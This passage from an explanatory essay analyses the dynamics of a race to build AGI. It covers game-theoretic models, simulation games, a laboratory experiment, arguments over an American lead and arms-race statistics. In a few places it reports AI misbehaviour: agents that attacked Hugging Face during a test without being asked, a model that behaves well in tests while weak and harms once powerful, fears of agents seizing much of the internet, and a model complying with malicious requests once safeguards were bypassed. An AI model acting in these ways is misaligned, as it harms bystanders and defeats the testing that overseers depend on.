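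|---|---|---|---|
| **2 teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 1/2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| **2 teams, e = 1, μ = 2** | 0 | 1/3 | 5/12 |
| **2 teams, e = 0.5, μ = 1** | 0 | 5/9 | 5/12 |
| **5 teams, e = 1, μ = 1** | 4/5 | 5/6 | 5/6 |

Doubling μ lowers the risk in every column, because cutting corners gives less of an advantage when skill matters more. μ is hard to change because it depends mostly on the technology, but Armstrong and colleagues suggest steering research towards approaches where taking risks brings little advantage.

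Halving enmity also lowers the risk in every column. In the no-information formula, enmity and the number of teams appear only as the product en, so halving enmity lowers the risk exactly as much as halving the number of teams. Enmity may be easier to change, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing it by building trust, sharing discoveries and merging rival projects.

Surprisingly, teams are always safest when they know nothing about any team's capabilities. Whether private or public information is more dangerous depends on the case. When capabilities are private, only weak teams take large risks, so the winner is reckless only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks whenever one rival is close behind. As μ grows, cases where all the teams are weak become much rarer than cases where the top two are close, so private information becomes the safer of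 the two, as in the second row of the table.

In the third row public information is safer, with a risk of 5/12 rather than 5/9. A runner-up that could tolerate the leader's victory will not risk much to prevent it, and a leader that can see this can be careful too. With two teams and enmity of 0.5, the formulas show that public information is safer as long as μ is below 5/3.

None of these fractions is a forecast, because nobody can measure e or μ for AGI. The model is useful mostly for showing the direction of each factor's effect.

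### The number of developers

Going from two teams to five raises the risk from 1/2 to 4/5 without information, and from 2/3 to 5/6 with either kind of information. The economist James Miller has likewise argued that more developers mean more risk-taking. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) also reports that, in a 2026 model by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, splitting a fixed pool of resources among more firms shifts the industry's spending towards speed.

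As an exception, adding teams can lower the risk in the 2013 model when capabilities are private and skill matters a great deal. Extra teams then make the winner less likely to be weak, and so less likely to be reckless. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. The risk is already small in that case, so the reduction offers little reassurance.

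Having more developers also adds risk, even if none of them rushes. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which found 72 AGI projects in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If any project can go ahead alone, the least cautious one may decide the outcome for everybody, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse. If ten developers each have an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous system safe and building it, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent.

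Most of those 72 projects had no realistic chance of reaching AGI, so the number of teams in the race, n, is probably much smaller. People also have some control over n, because it depends partly on the cost of chips and on how willing companies are to merge.

### What the model leaves out

The teams choose their level of safety only once. Real developers can slow down after a frightening test result or speed up after a rival's announcement. They can also reward a careful rival or retaliate against a reckless one, which is impossible in a single round.

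The model assumes that enmity is the same between every pair of teams, which is clearly false of states. Emery-Xu and colleagues presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain instead of Germany. An extra team should matter less if the others would not much mind it winning.

In the model, safety only slows a developer down. But Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that companies that release dangerous products can lose customers, face lawsuits and provoke regulation. They think these pressures are weaker for AI than for most products, because buyers cannot easily judge how safe a complex AI system is and some of the harm falls on people who never bought it. If some safety work also helps a developer win, as some writers claim, competition would encourage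 that work.

In the model, developers can also always choose total safety. If nobody yet knows how to build AGI safely at any speed, even a careful winner faces some risk, and ending the race would achieve less than it does in the model.

The model's largest omission is any chance for the teams to bargain. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) gives each team's expected payoff in the model as its expected safety multiplied by 1/n + (1 − e)(n − 1)/n. In the first case without information, that is 1/2 × 1/2, or 1/4. If both teams kept to total safety, each would expect 1/2, so racing halves both teams' expected payoffs. But if one team keeps to total safety, the other can raise its payoff from 0.50 to about 0.54 by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which lowers the careful team's payoff to 0.33. This has the structure of the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, and both teams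 would gain from a regulator that punished corner-cutting.

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a pact in which the trailing state gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact might not need a regulator, because each side loses its benefit if it cheats. When the rewards of being first are high, though, the pact prevents a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large.

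### Luck and information

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck. If k₁ and k₂ are the scores of two states, the first wins with probability:

exp(m·k₁) / (exp(m·k₁) + exp(m·k₂))

Here m measures how decisive the race is. A lead of 0.2 gives a state a 55 percent chance of winning when m = 1 and 88 percent when m = 10. As m grows without limit, the model approaches the 2013 model.

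More decisive races are generally more dangerous, since cutting corners gains little when luck will decide the winner. The states are still safest when they know nothing, but whether public information is safer than private information now depends on m. For μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is safer when m is below about 6 and more dangerous above it. With public information, the states may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions to win. The second effect outweighs the first only when a small lead is likely to be decisive.

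So the 2013 paper doesn't show that openness about AI progress is dangerous in general. The effect can also be small. With the same values of μ and enmity, the paper's formulas give a risk of about 49 percent whether information is private or public.

Emery-Xu and colleagues give some historical examples. During the missile gap, secrecy led the state that was ahead to hurry. In the space race, Sputnik showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead, and the United States hurried to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret from the 1970s without provoking its neighbours into a race. These examples fit the model, but they were chosen to illustrate it and may have other explanations. South Africa's neighbours, for instance, had little capacity to race.

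The bomb project also shows how a race's decisiveness can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet physicists were still publishing important results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed, and the Americans could forecast how long the remaining work would take. A race to AGI might follow the same course and become most dangerous near the end, when everyone can see what remains to be done. The race would presumably be more decisive if AGI needs only larger versions of existing systems than if it needs a new idea.

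Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which the loser, as well as the winner, can cause a disaster. If the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, each state benefits less from its own precautions and spends less on them. In the first worked case without information, safety falls from 1/2 to 1/4, so the risk of disaster rises from 1/2 to 3/4. This version of the race seems closer to real AI development, in which companies test and release many powerful systems before anyone wins.

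Emery-Xu and colleagues report that, in a model by Stafford and others, a wider gap between leader and laggard makes the race safer when enmity is low and more dangerous when it is high. In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. A very hostile laggard with little left to lose may not wait to catch up.

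### When a safety rule would help

*To regulate or not* (2019), by Han and colleagues, describes a race with many rounds. In each round, a team either follows safety procedures, which take time and money, or ignores them, which makes it faster but exposes it to a disaster of its own.

A simplified version shows when a rule requiring safety would help the teams. Suppose two equal teams run one race after another, and the winner of each race takes the whole prize, which is worth 1. The only drawback of precautions is lost time, and an unsafe team moves 1.5 times as fast as a safe one. An unsafe winner loses its prize with probability p. In the time one race takes at the safe speed, two safe teams expect to win 0.5 each, and two unsafe teams expect 0.75(1 − p) each. If only one team is unsafe, it expects 1.5(1 − p) and the safe team gets nothing.

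| Risk p | What the teams face | Effect of a rule requiring safety |
|---|---|---|
| **Below 1/3** | Both do better if neither takes precautions | Makes both teams poorer |
| **Between 1/3 and 2/3** | A prisoner's dilemma | Makes both better off, but needs enforcement |
| **Above 2/3** | A stag hunt | Makes both better off, and may need only mutual trust |

The top row is a real argument against regulating every AI race the same way, since speed has benefits too. But the argument assumes that the unsafe team bears all the risk. An AGI disaster could harm billions of people who would not have shared the prize, and they would want precautions at much lower values of p.

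Public exposure can partly substitute for regulation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that people discover a team's unsafe conduct and refuse to use its products. Suppose that p is 1/2 and that a team loses everything it would have won if it is discovered. An unsafe team facing a safe one expects 0.75 if it never gets caught, so being safe is better when the chance of discovery is above one in three. This could deter companies that sell to the public, but it would not do much to deter a secret military programme.

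### Rivals that can stop

In all the models so far, somebody builds the technology, but states could also decline to. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives each state a choice between pausing completely and racing with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If that risk is combined with the 2013 payoffs for two equal rivals at maximum enmity, racing is worth 0.85 × 1/2, or 42.5 percent of an outright victory, to each state. Both should prefer a joint pause if they value the world as it is more than that, which seems likely for two rich countries with nuclear weapons. But a state that paused alone would hand its rival the victory.

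*Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the case for racing that treats the race as a prisoner's dilemma. It argues that racing has smaller benefits than its supporters think and makes the rival more likely to race too. If so, a state cannot treat its rival's choice as fixed when deciding whether to race.

Several models from 2026 represent this as a game between firms over time. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose at every moment how fast to advance, from zero to a maximum speed of one. Safety research advances at a fixed rate below that maximum. If that rate is 0.6 and the firms advance at full speed, the gap between the technology and what people know how to make safe grows by 0.4 a year. The risk of a disaster that hits both firms increases with the gap.

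At intermediate levels of risk, both racing and pacing (keeping development in step with safety) are equilibria, as in a stag hunt. Faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. But the racing equilibrium remains even when safety research moves almost as fast as the firms can, so better safety research alone might not end a race.

*Racing to Ruin* (2026) reaches a similar result for firms that can stop permanently. When the danger is high relative to profits, each firm prefers to stop if and only if its rivals stop. If the firms cannot observe each other well, they enter a war of attrition, in which each continues in the hope that the others will stop first.

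In a single-round race, a team can use knowledge of its rival's capability only to judge how fast it must move. Over many rounds, it can also use that knowledge to check that its rival is holding back and respond if it isn't. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* reports that, in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. The finding that ignorance is safest therefore applies to races where no agreement is possible, because ignorance may prevent an agreement that rivals could otherwise reach.

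### Simulation games

Models assume that people calculate, but Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game about the development of advanced AI, lets researchers observe what people do in a simulated race. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games, totaling almost 200 hours of play, between September 2020 and July 2024.

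Players usually form four teams, which represent the United States, China and two technology companies. Each turn covers two years. A team divides its researchers among projects and takes up to two policy actions, such as signing a treaty, stealing a rival's research or recruiting scientists. It can keep some moves secret. Teams that reach the most advanced AI, which includes AGI, normally roll dice to learn whether it is safe. Earlier safety research can improve their chances.

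In the games, companies almost always raced each other when research was public. They spent much of their time telling governments how important safety was, but put most of their own effort into capability. Near the end, they often ignored safety until the last moment or tried to get governments to pay for it. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team about to deploy its AI the option to wait. No team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns, although many of the players worked on AI risk or were training to.

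Agreements to slow down or develop the technology jointly were rare, and at least one team with a lot of research capacity usually broke them. Nearly all the games that went well involved coordination between states, and some involved a pause before anyone reached AGI. Pausing early seems to have been easier than holding back a finished system.

This is weak evidence about the real world. The findings are the recollections of three facilitators who also designed the game and co-wrote the paper, and written records covered only 17 of the 43 games. They designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted, and they deliberately made progress fast. The players representing China were mostly Western. Players who want to win also have little reason to hold back on the last turn, whereas a real company expects to keep operating.

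Even so, the refusal to delay is hard to dismiss entirely, because the rules did not require it and one might have expected people who worry about AI to be more willing than most to wait.

### A laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested behaviour under more controlled conditions, analysing the choices of 338 people who played online in pairs, each as a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate reward. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players split them.

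Choosing Unsafe also raised a player's risk of a setback, and a winner that had a setback lost everything it had earned. A player who chose Unsafe every time had a 10, 60 or 90 percent risk, depending on the group, and one who chose it half the time had half that risk.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. Players facing a 90 percent risk were not significantly more careful than those facing a 60 percent risk. A player's general willingness to take risks, measured beforehand, did not predict how often that player chose Unsafe.

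Many players chose Unsafe even at the 90 percent level, which was not necessarily reckless. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe earn 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe just once, that player wins by half a step and faces only a 10 percent risk of a setback, so their expected score is about 99 points. Cutting a few corners is very profitable when a tiny lead wins the whole prize, as in the 2013 model when rivals are close.

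The paper's main findings are exploratory, because the researchers looked for patterns after seeing their predictions fail. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so. When the two were level and the player had just chosen Safe, an opponent's Unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds. This is the most reliable result, and it held in every version of the analysis.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen Unsafe and their opponent had chosen Safe, being behind slightly lowered the estimated odds of choosing Unsafe again.

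The experiment cannot show that competition makes people reckless, because everyone in it was competing. Its setbacks also hurt only the player who had them, while people fear that an AGI disaster would hurt rivals and bystanders too. The experiment gives some support to the models in which rivals respond to each other. Players were more likely to switch to Safe after their opponent had chosen it, which suggests that people may copy a rival's restraint as well as its recklessness.

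### Conditions for cooperation between developers

Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, treat responsible development as a problem of collective action. Many companies would like to take more care but fear losing ground to those that don't. The paper lists five things that make cooperation more likely:

- **High Trust:** each company expects the others to cooperate.
- **Shared Upside:** all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates.
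- **Low Exposure:** a company loses little if it cooperates and the others do not.
- **Low Advantage:** a company gains little by exploiting the others' cooperation.
- **Shared Downside:** all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

In the earlier stag hunt, a side should hold back if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to do the same. High Trust raises that likelihood, and the other four conditions lower the 50% threshold.

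| Condition | Change to the example | Trust needed |
|---|---|---|
| **No change** | | 1/2 |
| **Shared Upside** | Joint restraint is worth 5 instead of 4 | 1/3 |
| **Low Exposure** | Restraint alone is worth 1.5 instead of 1 | 1/3 |
| **Low Advantage** | Racing alone is worth 2 instead of 3 | 1/3 |
| **Shared Downside** | A joint race is worth 1.5 instead of 2 | 1/3 |

Trust alone is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains more by racing while the other holds back than it does when both hold back. The payoff from joint restraint must first rise (Shared Upside), or the payoff from racing alone must fall (Low Advantage), until joint restraint is worth more.

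Askell and colleagues propose four ways to create these conditions. Companies could correct harmful misconceptions about AI development, such as an exaggerated belief that everyone else is racing. They could also collaborate on research problems, open more of their work to oversight, and reward companies that follow safety standards. Joint research would add to the shared upside, and oversight would give companies better grounds for trust.

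How much cooperation is needed depends on how valuable it is to be first. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that AI may offer little first-mover advantage, since a later company can learn from the leader's research and mistakes and face less uncertainty about regulation. They describe their analysis as a pessimistic case, which assumes the advantage is at least moderate. If AGI could bring lasting dominance, the advantage would be far larger than that, and cooperation would be hardest on the technology with the highest stakes.

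Within one country, a regulator can also fine companies that cut corners, which lowers the advantage of doing so, and inspect them, which reduces how much cooperating companies stand to lose if their rivals don't cooperate. No authority above the United States and China can do this, so they would have to create these conditions by agreement.

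## The case that competing, or winning, makes outcomes better

The physicist Max Tegmark, who opposes racing, says that many people who work on AI safety now favour racing to build superintelligence safely. They think somebody will build it anyway, so it should be their own side. Others think competition is good in itself, because it spreads power or rewards careful developers. These views are hard to combine, since a country with a commanding lead doesn't face much competition.

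### A lead to spend on safety

Suppose a country is two years ahead of its closest rival when its best AI starts to behave strangely. It can stop for six months to find out why and still be eighteen months ahead. A country with a two-month lead would end the same pause four months behind.

Aschenbrenner argues for an American lead in his essay series Situational Awareness. He expects the most dangerous period to come when AI is rapidly improving AI. He says the leader may then need to delay for six months, or to move much of its computing power from making models stronger to making them safe. It can do either by giving up part of its lead.

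The argument assumes that extra time makes AI safer. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, defends this assumption in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models then were too weak to show the behaviour researchers needed to study. He thinks an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk, though he doesn't say by how much.

It also assumes that a leader will spend its lead on safety. One encouraging example is Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. In April 2026 the company gave it only to selected partners. According to Anthropic's *2028* (2026), access to the model helped Firefox fix more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. A company with a rival close behind might have felt more pressure to sell the model to everyone. But restricting a product is easier than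 pausing research, and this account is Anthropic's own.

Other evidence gives less reason to expect a leader to slow down for safety. In the simulation games described earlier, no team delayed deployment because of imminent safety concerns. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump opposed calls to slow down, arguing that the United States could not risk losing its lead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Even in the future that Anthropic hopes for, American models in 2028 are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is still growing. If a leader always wants a bigger lead, it may never decide to slow down.

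The lead may also be too small. If it is three to nine months, a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. Bauschard (2026) reports in *The Race to What?* that Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead of China.

A single company also can't use the US lead over China to slow down on its own. If Anthropic stopped for six months while OpenAI carried on, the United States would still be ahead of China, but Anthropic would probably be behind OpenAI. The American companies would have to slow down together. Amodei wants them to, but says that some forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

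A country with a lead in computing power can also give up some of it for safety. Anthropic cites an estimate that, with stricter export controls, the United States would have about eleven times as much computing power as China's AI sector. American developers could then match China's entire effort with a tenth of their chips and use the rest for safety research and serving customers. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the safety rules now being proposed would affect the race by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. If that figure is right, a tenfold advantage would still be about 9.8-fold under those rules, and rivalry with China is a poor reason to reject them. A six-month delay would reduce the lead much more than these rules would.

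None of this works if China can steal the American models, as Aschenbrenner himself warns. He expected the government to respond by tightening security. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a 2026 review of his forecasts, finds that commercial deals and looser export controls went against that expectation, and that his forecasts were more accurate on computing and energy than on politics.

Shulman and Armstrong suggest that a country with a decisive advantage could also enforce safety rules on everyone and "go slow" from then on. But it would first have to survive building the AI that gave it the advantage, which it might have built in a hurry.

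### AGI in the hands of an authoritarian rival

Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." Dictators have always depended on soldiers, police and informers, who can refuse orders or change sides. AI could watch every citizen for signs of dissent, and robots could enforce the dictator's orders without refusing. Aschenbrenner fears that such a dictatorship could last forever. He says that American values being better is only part of his worry. He doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world that can still discover and correct its mistakes.

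On this view, avoiding a Chinese victory is worth some extra risk of an accident. Amodei adds that Chinese developers would run risks that American companies are trying to prevent, so losing the race wouldn't avoid accidents either. Anthropic reports that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common method of bypassing safeguards, DeepSeek's model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for American models.

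These figures are good evidence that Chinese models have weaker safeguards against misuse, but much weaker evidence about which country is more likely to lose control of an AGI. In July 2026, agents from OpenAI, an American company, attacked the website Hugging Face during a test without anyone asking them to, and Amodei says similar but less severe incidents have happened at Anthropic.

An American victory might not stop the Chinese government from using AI against its own citizens. The government can do this without being the first to build AGI, and Anthropic says the government already does, most notably in Xinjiang. An American victory would stop it only if the United States kept China from ever getting AGI or forced its government to change. Aschenbrenner proposes neither. Once an American victory is certain, he would offer China a deal that shares the peaceful benefits of superintelligence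 and guarantees noninterference in its affairs, so repression inside China could continue under his plan.

The remaining danger is to other countries. Aschenbrenner compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American advantage in the Gulf War of 1991, when the coalition lost 292 soldiers and Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and if a nuclear-armed country that came second could still deter an attack, a Chinese victory would be much less terrible for the United States, though perhaps not for Taiwan. Bauschard complains that people who warn of a Chinese lead rarely say which abilities China would lead in, by how much or for how long, even though China could hold the lead in models for only a month.

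### Weighing a rival's victory against disaster

A simple calculation shows how bad a rival's victory must be to justify racing. Suppose that if the United States doesn't race, it has a 50 percent chance of winning, China has a 45 percent chance, and there is a 5 percent chance of a disaster that ruins both. Racing would raise the United States' chance to 70 percent, lower China's to 20 percent, and raise the chance of disaster to 10 percent.

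Count an American victory as a loss of 0 and a disaster as a loss of 1. Let d be the loss from a Chinese victory on the same scale, which is what the race models call enmity. The expected losses are:

without racing: 0.05 + 0.45d

with racing: 0.10 + 0.20d

Racing is better when 0.25d is greater than 0.05, which means when d is greater than 0.2.

| Loss from a Chinese victory (d) | Expected loss without racing | Expected loss with racing |
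|---|---|---|
| **0.05** | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| **0.2** | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| **0.5** | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| **1** | 0.50 | 0.30 |

With these numbers, the United States should race if a Chinese victory would be more than a fifth as bad as a disaster. People who expect a Chinese victory to lead to a permanent world dictatorship would probably think it is that bad, while those who expect China to gain a few years of commercial and military advantage probably wouldn't.

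It also depends on what the disaster is. Shulman and Armstrong point out that extinction would kill everyone alive and prevent all future generations, whereas even a terrible nuclear war would probably leave survivors who could rebuild. If the disaster is extinction, a Chinese victory could be dreadful and still be less than a fifth as bad. But they warn that a country with a monopoly on AGI could establish permanent totalitarianism, which is harder to dismiss as less bad than extinction.

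People who agree about d can still disagree about the probabilities that set the threshold. The threshold is the extra risk of disaster from racing divided by the fall in the rival's chance of winning, here 0.05/0.25, or 0.2. If racing raised the risk of disaster to 20 percent and still cut China's chance of winning to 20 percent, the threshold would be 0.6. Tegmark writes in *The Hopium Wars* that if the United States fights China in an AGI race, "the only winners will be machines". If he is right that neither country could control what it built, it hardly matters which builds it first.

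The answer also depends on who is asking. A Brazilian might see less difference between an American and a Chinese victory than an American does, and so assign a lower value to d. But a disaster would be just as bad for Brazil, and Brazil has little say in whether the United States races.

### How the rival sees it

The calculation assumes that China does the same thing whether or not the United States races. But China can make the same calculation about an American victory. Suppose the probabilities for the four possible combinations are these:

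| | United States wins | China wins | Disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Neither races** | 50% | 45% | 5% |
| **Only the United States races** | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| **Only China races** | 20% | 70% | 10% |
| **Both race** | 45% | 40% | 15% |

Suppose each government puts the loss from its rival's victory at d. If d is greater than 0.2, each does better by racing, whatever the other does. But as long as d is below 2, both would prefer that neither raced (the top row) than that both did (the bottom row), so between those values they face a prisoner's dilemma. At d = 0.5, for instance, the expected loss to the United States is 0.28 if neither races and 0.35 if both do. Fear of a rival's victory is therefore a reason to race when no agreement is possible, and also a reason to want an agreement that both sides can enforce.

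Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be too unstable, because a country that cheated might gain a decisive advantage within months. He would rather the United States win first and negotiate afterwards. But China can already foresee that it would then have to rely on the promises of a country that no longer needed its consent.

Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, proposes a coalition of democracies. Its members would share chips, deny them to adversaries and defend each other. They would also have to reject AI-powered repression. He hopes the benefits of joining would eventually draw in the whole world. This is more open than a plan for one country to win, but China's leaders could join only by giving up methods they use to govern.

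The Chinese side seems to see American plans as hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the state-run newspaper Global Times, which described Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to hold China back and preserve America's "monopolistic hegemony". *Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing superintelligence as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world that Aschenbrenner describes. Bauschard warns that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it has little time left to act.

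A hostile editorial doesn't prove that China will race. But the public record doesn't show that China is racing to AGI yet, so provoking it may still make things worse. In this example, if the United States races alone, its chance of winning rises by 20 percentage points. If China responds by racing too, the United States ends up with a slightly lower chance of winning than it started with and three times the risk of disaster.

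### Several holders instead of one

If democracies won the race, somebody would still control AGI. Amodei worries that neither governments nor companies can be trusted with it alone. A government could use an army of drones to carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse. A company could become powerful enough to capture the state, and he cites the East India Company, which took on some of a state's powers. According to Kumari, Sam Altman has also named the concentration of power in one person or company as one of the two major risks of AI.

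Competition can limit the concentration of power. If several companies or states have AGI of about the same strength, none of them can easily dominate the others, and people who distrust one developer can use another. Amodei proposes, for example, that anyone facing legal action by the government should have access to AI at least as capable as the government's. That access would be hard to guarantee if the government owned the only developer.

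But five developers create more risk of an accident than one. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 23 percent, compared with 5 percent for a single developer. If tyranny is half as bad as a disaster, having five developers is better than having one only if it lowers the chance of tyranny by more than about 35 percentage points. The reduction would have to be larger if competition made each developer less careful.

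Competition also does little to spread power if the race is winner-take-all. If a lead of a few weeks turns into dominance, one company will end up with all the power even if five start out level. Rivals can restrain each other only if they stay close, which requires either that AGI speeds up research only modestly or that the leader's discoveries spread quickly.

Another way to limit a single holder is to divide control within one project, so that no president or chief executive can command the AI alone. Amodei suggests that courts and legislatures should oversee autonomous weapons, and that AI companies should have stronger internal checks than most private firms. This avoids the extra accidents, but the checks have to work quickly enough. In the ECPS interview *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, researcher Tom Davidson questions whether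 elections, courts and legislative debate can keep up with events that move at machine speed.

The argument for having several holders of AGI is also hard to reconcile with the argument for an American lead. If it is dangerous for anyone to have unchallenged power, it is dangerous for a democracy to have it. Applied consistently, the argument also supports China having AGI, which few people who want the US to win the race accept.

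### What the market punishes

Developers have a commercial reason to make AI do what people want, because a model that ignores instructions or deletes a customer's files is a bad product. Some of the research that makes AI more useful also makes it safer. Amodei wants AI companies to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". If a careful company attracts more customers, its rivals will have to become more careful too.

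Anthropic's success gives this argument some support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks the public should not trust Amodei with so much power, but agrees that Anthropic is beating OpenAI and has had two profitable quarters in a row. So paying attention to safety doesn't seem to ruin a company. It is much less clear that customers chose Anthropic for its attention to safety rather than for how well its models wrote code.

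Buyers can punish a developer for failures they notice, but Askell and colleagues pointed out that some of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital, for example, the model has done what its user wanted. If anyone can download the model, users can also remove any safeguards it had.

Some dangerous systems may give buyers no warning. Shulman and Armstrong point out that an AI could behave well during tests because it is weak, and cause great harm only once it is powerful. Until then, it would sell as a safe product. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so customers' complaints could not have prevented the attack. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Customers can punish a company only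 after something goes wrong, which is too late if the first serious failure is a catastrophe.

Amodei doesn't expect the market to solve this by itself. He says commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and he compares advanced AI to cars, aeroplanes and drugs. Airlines lose passengers when their planes crash, but governments still test aircraft before anyone may fly in them. He wants independent experts to test the most powerful models, and the government to have the authority to block those that are too dangerous.

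Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. He argues that regulation shapes what markets reward. A law that made developers pay for harm to strangers, for instance, would give them a reason to prevent the attack on the hospital. It would do less to prevent a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

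## Arms races, war and preventive attack

A race to AGI could also lead to war, even if everybody's AI works as intended. According to an old maxim, states that want peace should prepare for war, because nobody wants to attack a strong opponent. The opposing view is that these preparations create a security dilemma, which lasts until one state decides to fight before its position gets worse. Since the 1970s, political scientists have tested these views by counting how often arms races ended in war.

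### The record of past arms races

In *Arms Races and Escalation*, Wallace (1979) compared 99 disputes between great powers. For each dispute, he multiplied the rates at which the two sides had been expanding their militaries. A high product meant that both had been arming quickly, which he counted as an arms race. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 ended in war, compared with 3 of the other 71.

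Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, criticised both the index and the list of disputes, and could not reproduce the result. The index multiplied the two sides' growth rates, so a one-sided build-up could count as a race. Growth of 20 percent on one side and 5 percent on the other gives the same product as 10 percent on both. Wallace had also split the world wars into separate pairs of states, so a single war could supply many of his cases. One pair was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when both had been fighting other countries for years.

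Diehl counted an arms race only if both sides had raised military spending by at least about 8 percent a year over the three years before the dispute. When he applied this test to disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970, most of the difference disappeared. In *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation* (1997), Susan Sample then tried to settle the argument by combining several definitions of an arms race with several lists of disputes. Her row in the table uses Diehl's definition and a longer list of disputes.

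| Study | Disputes | Wars after an arms race | Wars without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
| Diehl | 86 | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 257 | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races had no connection with war, chance alone would produce a gap as large as Diehl's about three times in ten, so he found no clear link. But 13 arms races are too few to rule one out. Chance would produce a gap as large as Sample's only about three times in ten thousand. She found a significant link whichever definition and list she used, and the link remained when she removed the disputed pairs from the world wars.

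Sample's figures are the most believable of the three. They suggest that disputes after an arms race were about three times as likely to end in war, though roughly three-quarters of them still ended without one.

All three studies begin with disputes that had already broken out, so they leave out any arms race that frightened two states into avoiding a quarrel. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison (2005), in *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles*, argued that earlier researchers therefore could not tell whether arms races provoke conflict or deter it. They instead studied long-standing rivals, including in years without a dispute, and found that arms races made both disputes and wars more likely. This is evidence against the old maxim, at least for conventional weapons.

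### Why the correlation may mislead

States that hate each other are more likely both to arm and to fight. That could produce figures much like Sample's even if arming had no effect. Suppose 5 percent of 100 mild disputes and 25 percent of 100 bitter ones end in war. Arms races come before 20 of the mild disputes and 80 of the bitter ones.

| | Mild disputes | Bitter disputes | Total wars |
|---|---|---|---|
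| **After an arms race** | 1 war in 20 | 20 wars in 80 | 21 in 100 |
| **Without an arms race** | 4 wars in 80 | 5 wars in 20 | 9 in 100 |

In this example, war is more than twice as common after an arms race, although the weapons caused none of the wars. Something other than the weapons may also explain part of the link between arms races and war in the real figures. Rider (2013) found in *Uncertainty, salient stakes, and the causes of conventional arms races* that states are most likely to race when they are already competing over something important to both.

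The political scientist Charles Glaser argued in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* (2004) that the useful question is whether a state would have been safer if it had not armed. Even a perfect measure of how arms races affect the risk of war would not tell a government what to do. On Glaser's account, a state should build up its arms when its rival is determined to expand, or when attacking is so much easier than defending that falling slightly behind risks defeat. It should not do so when it is already secure or could protect itself without threatening anyone, because extra weapons then make a nervous rival more dangerous. On this view, if a state was right to arm and war came anyway, the cause was the state's situation rather than its decision to arm.

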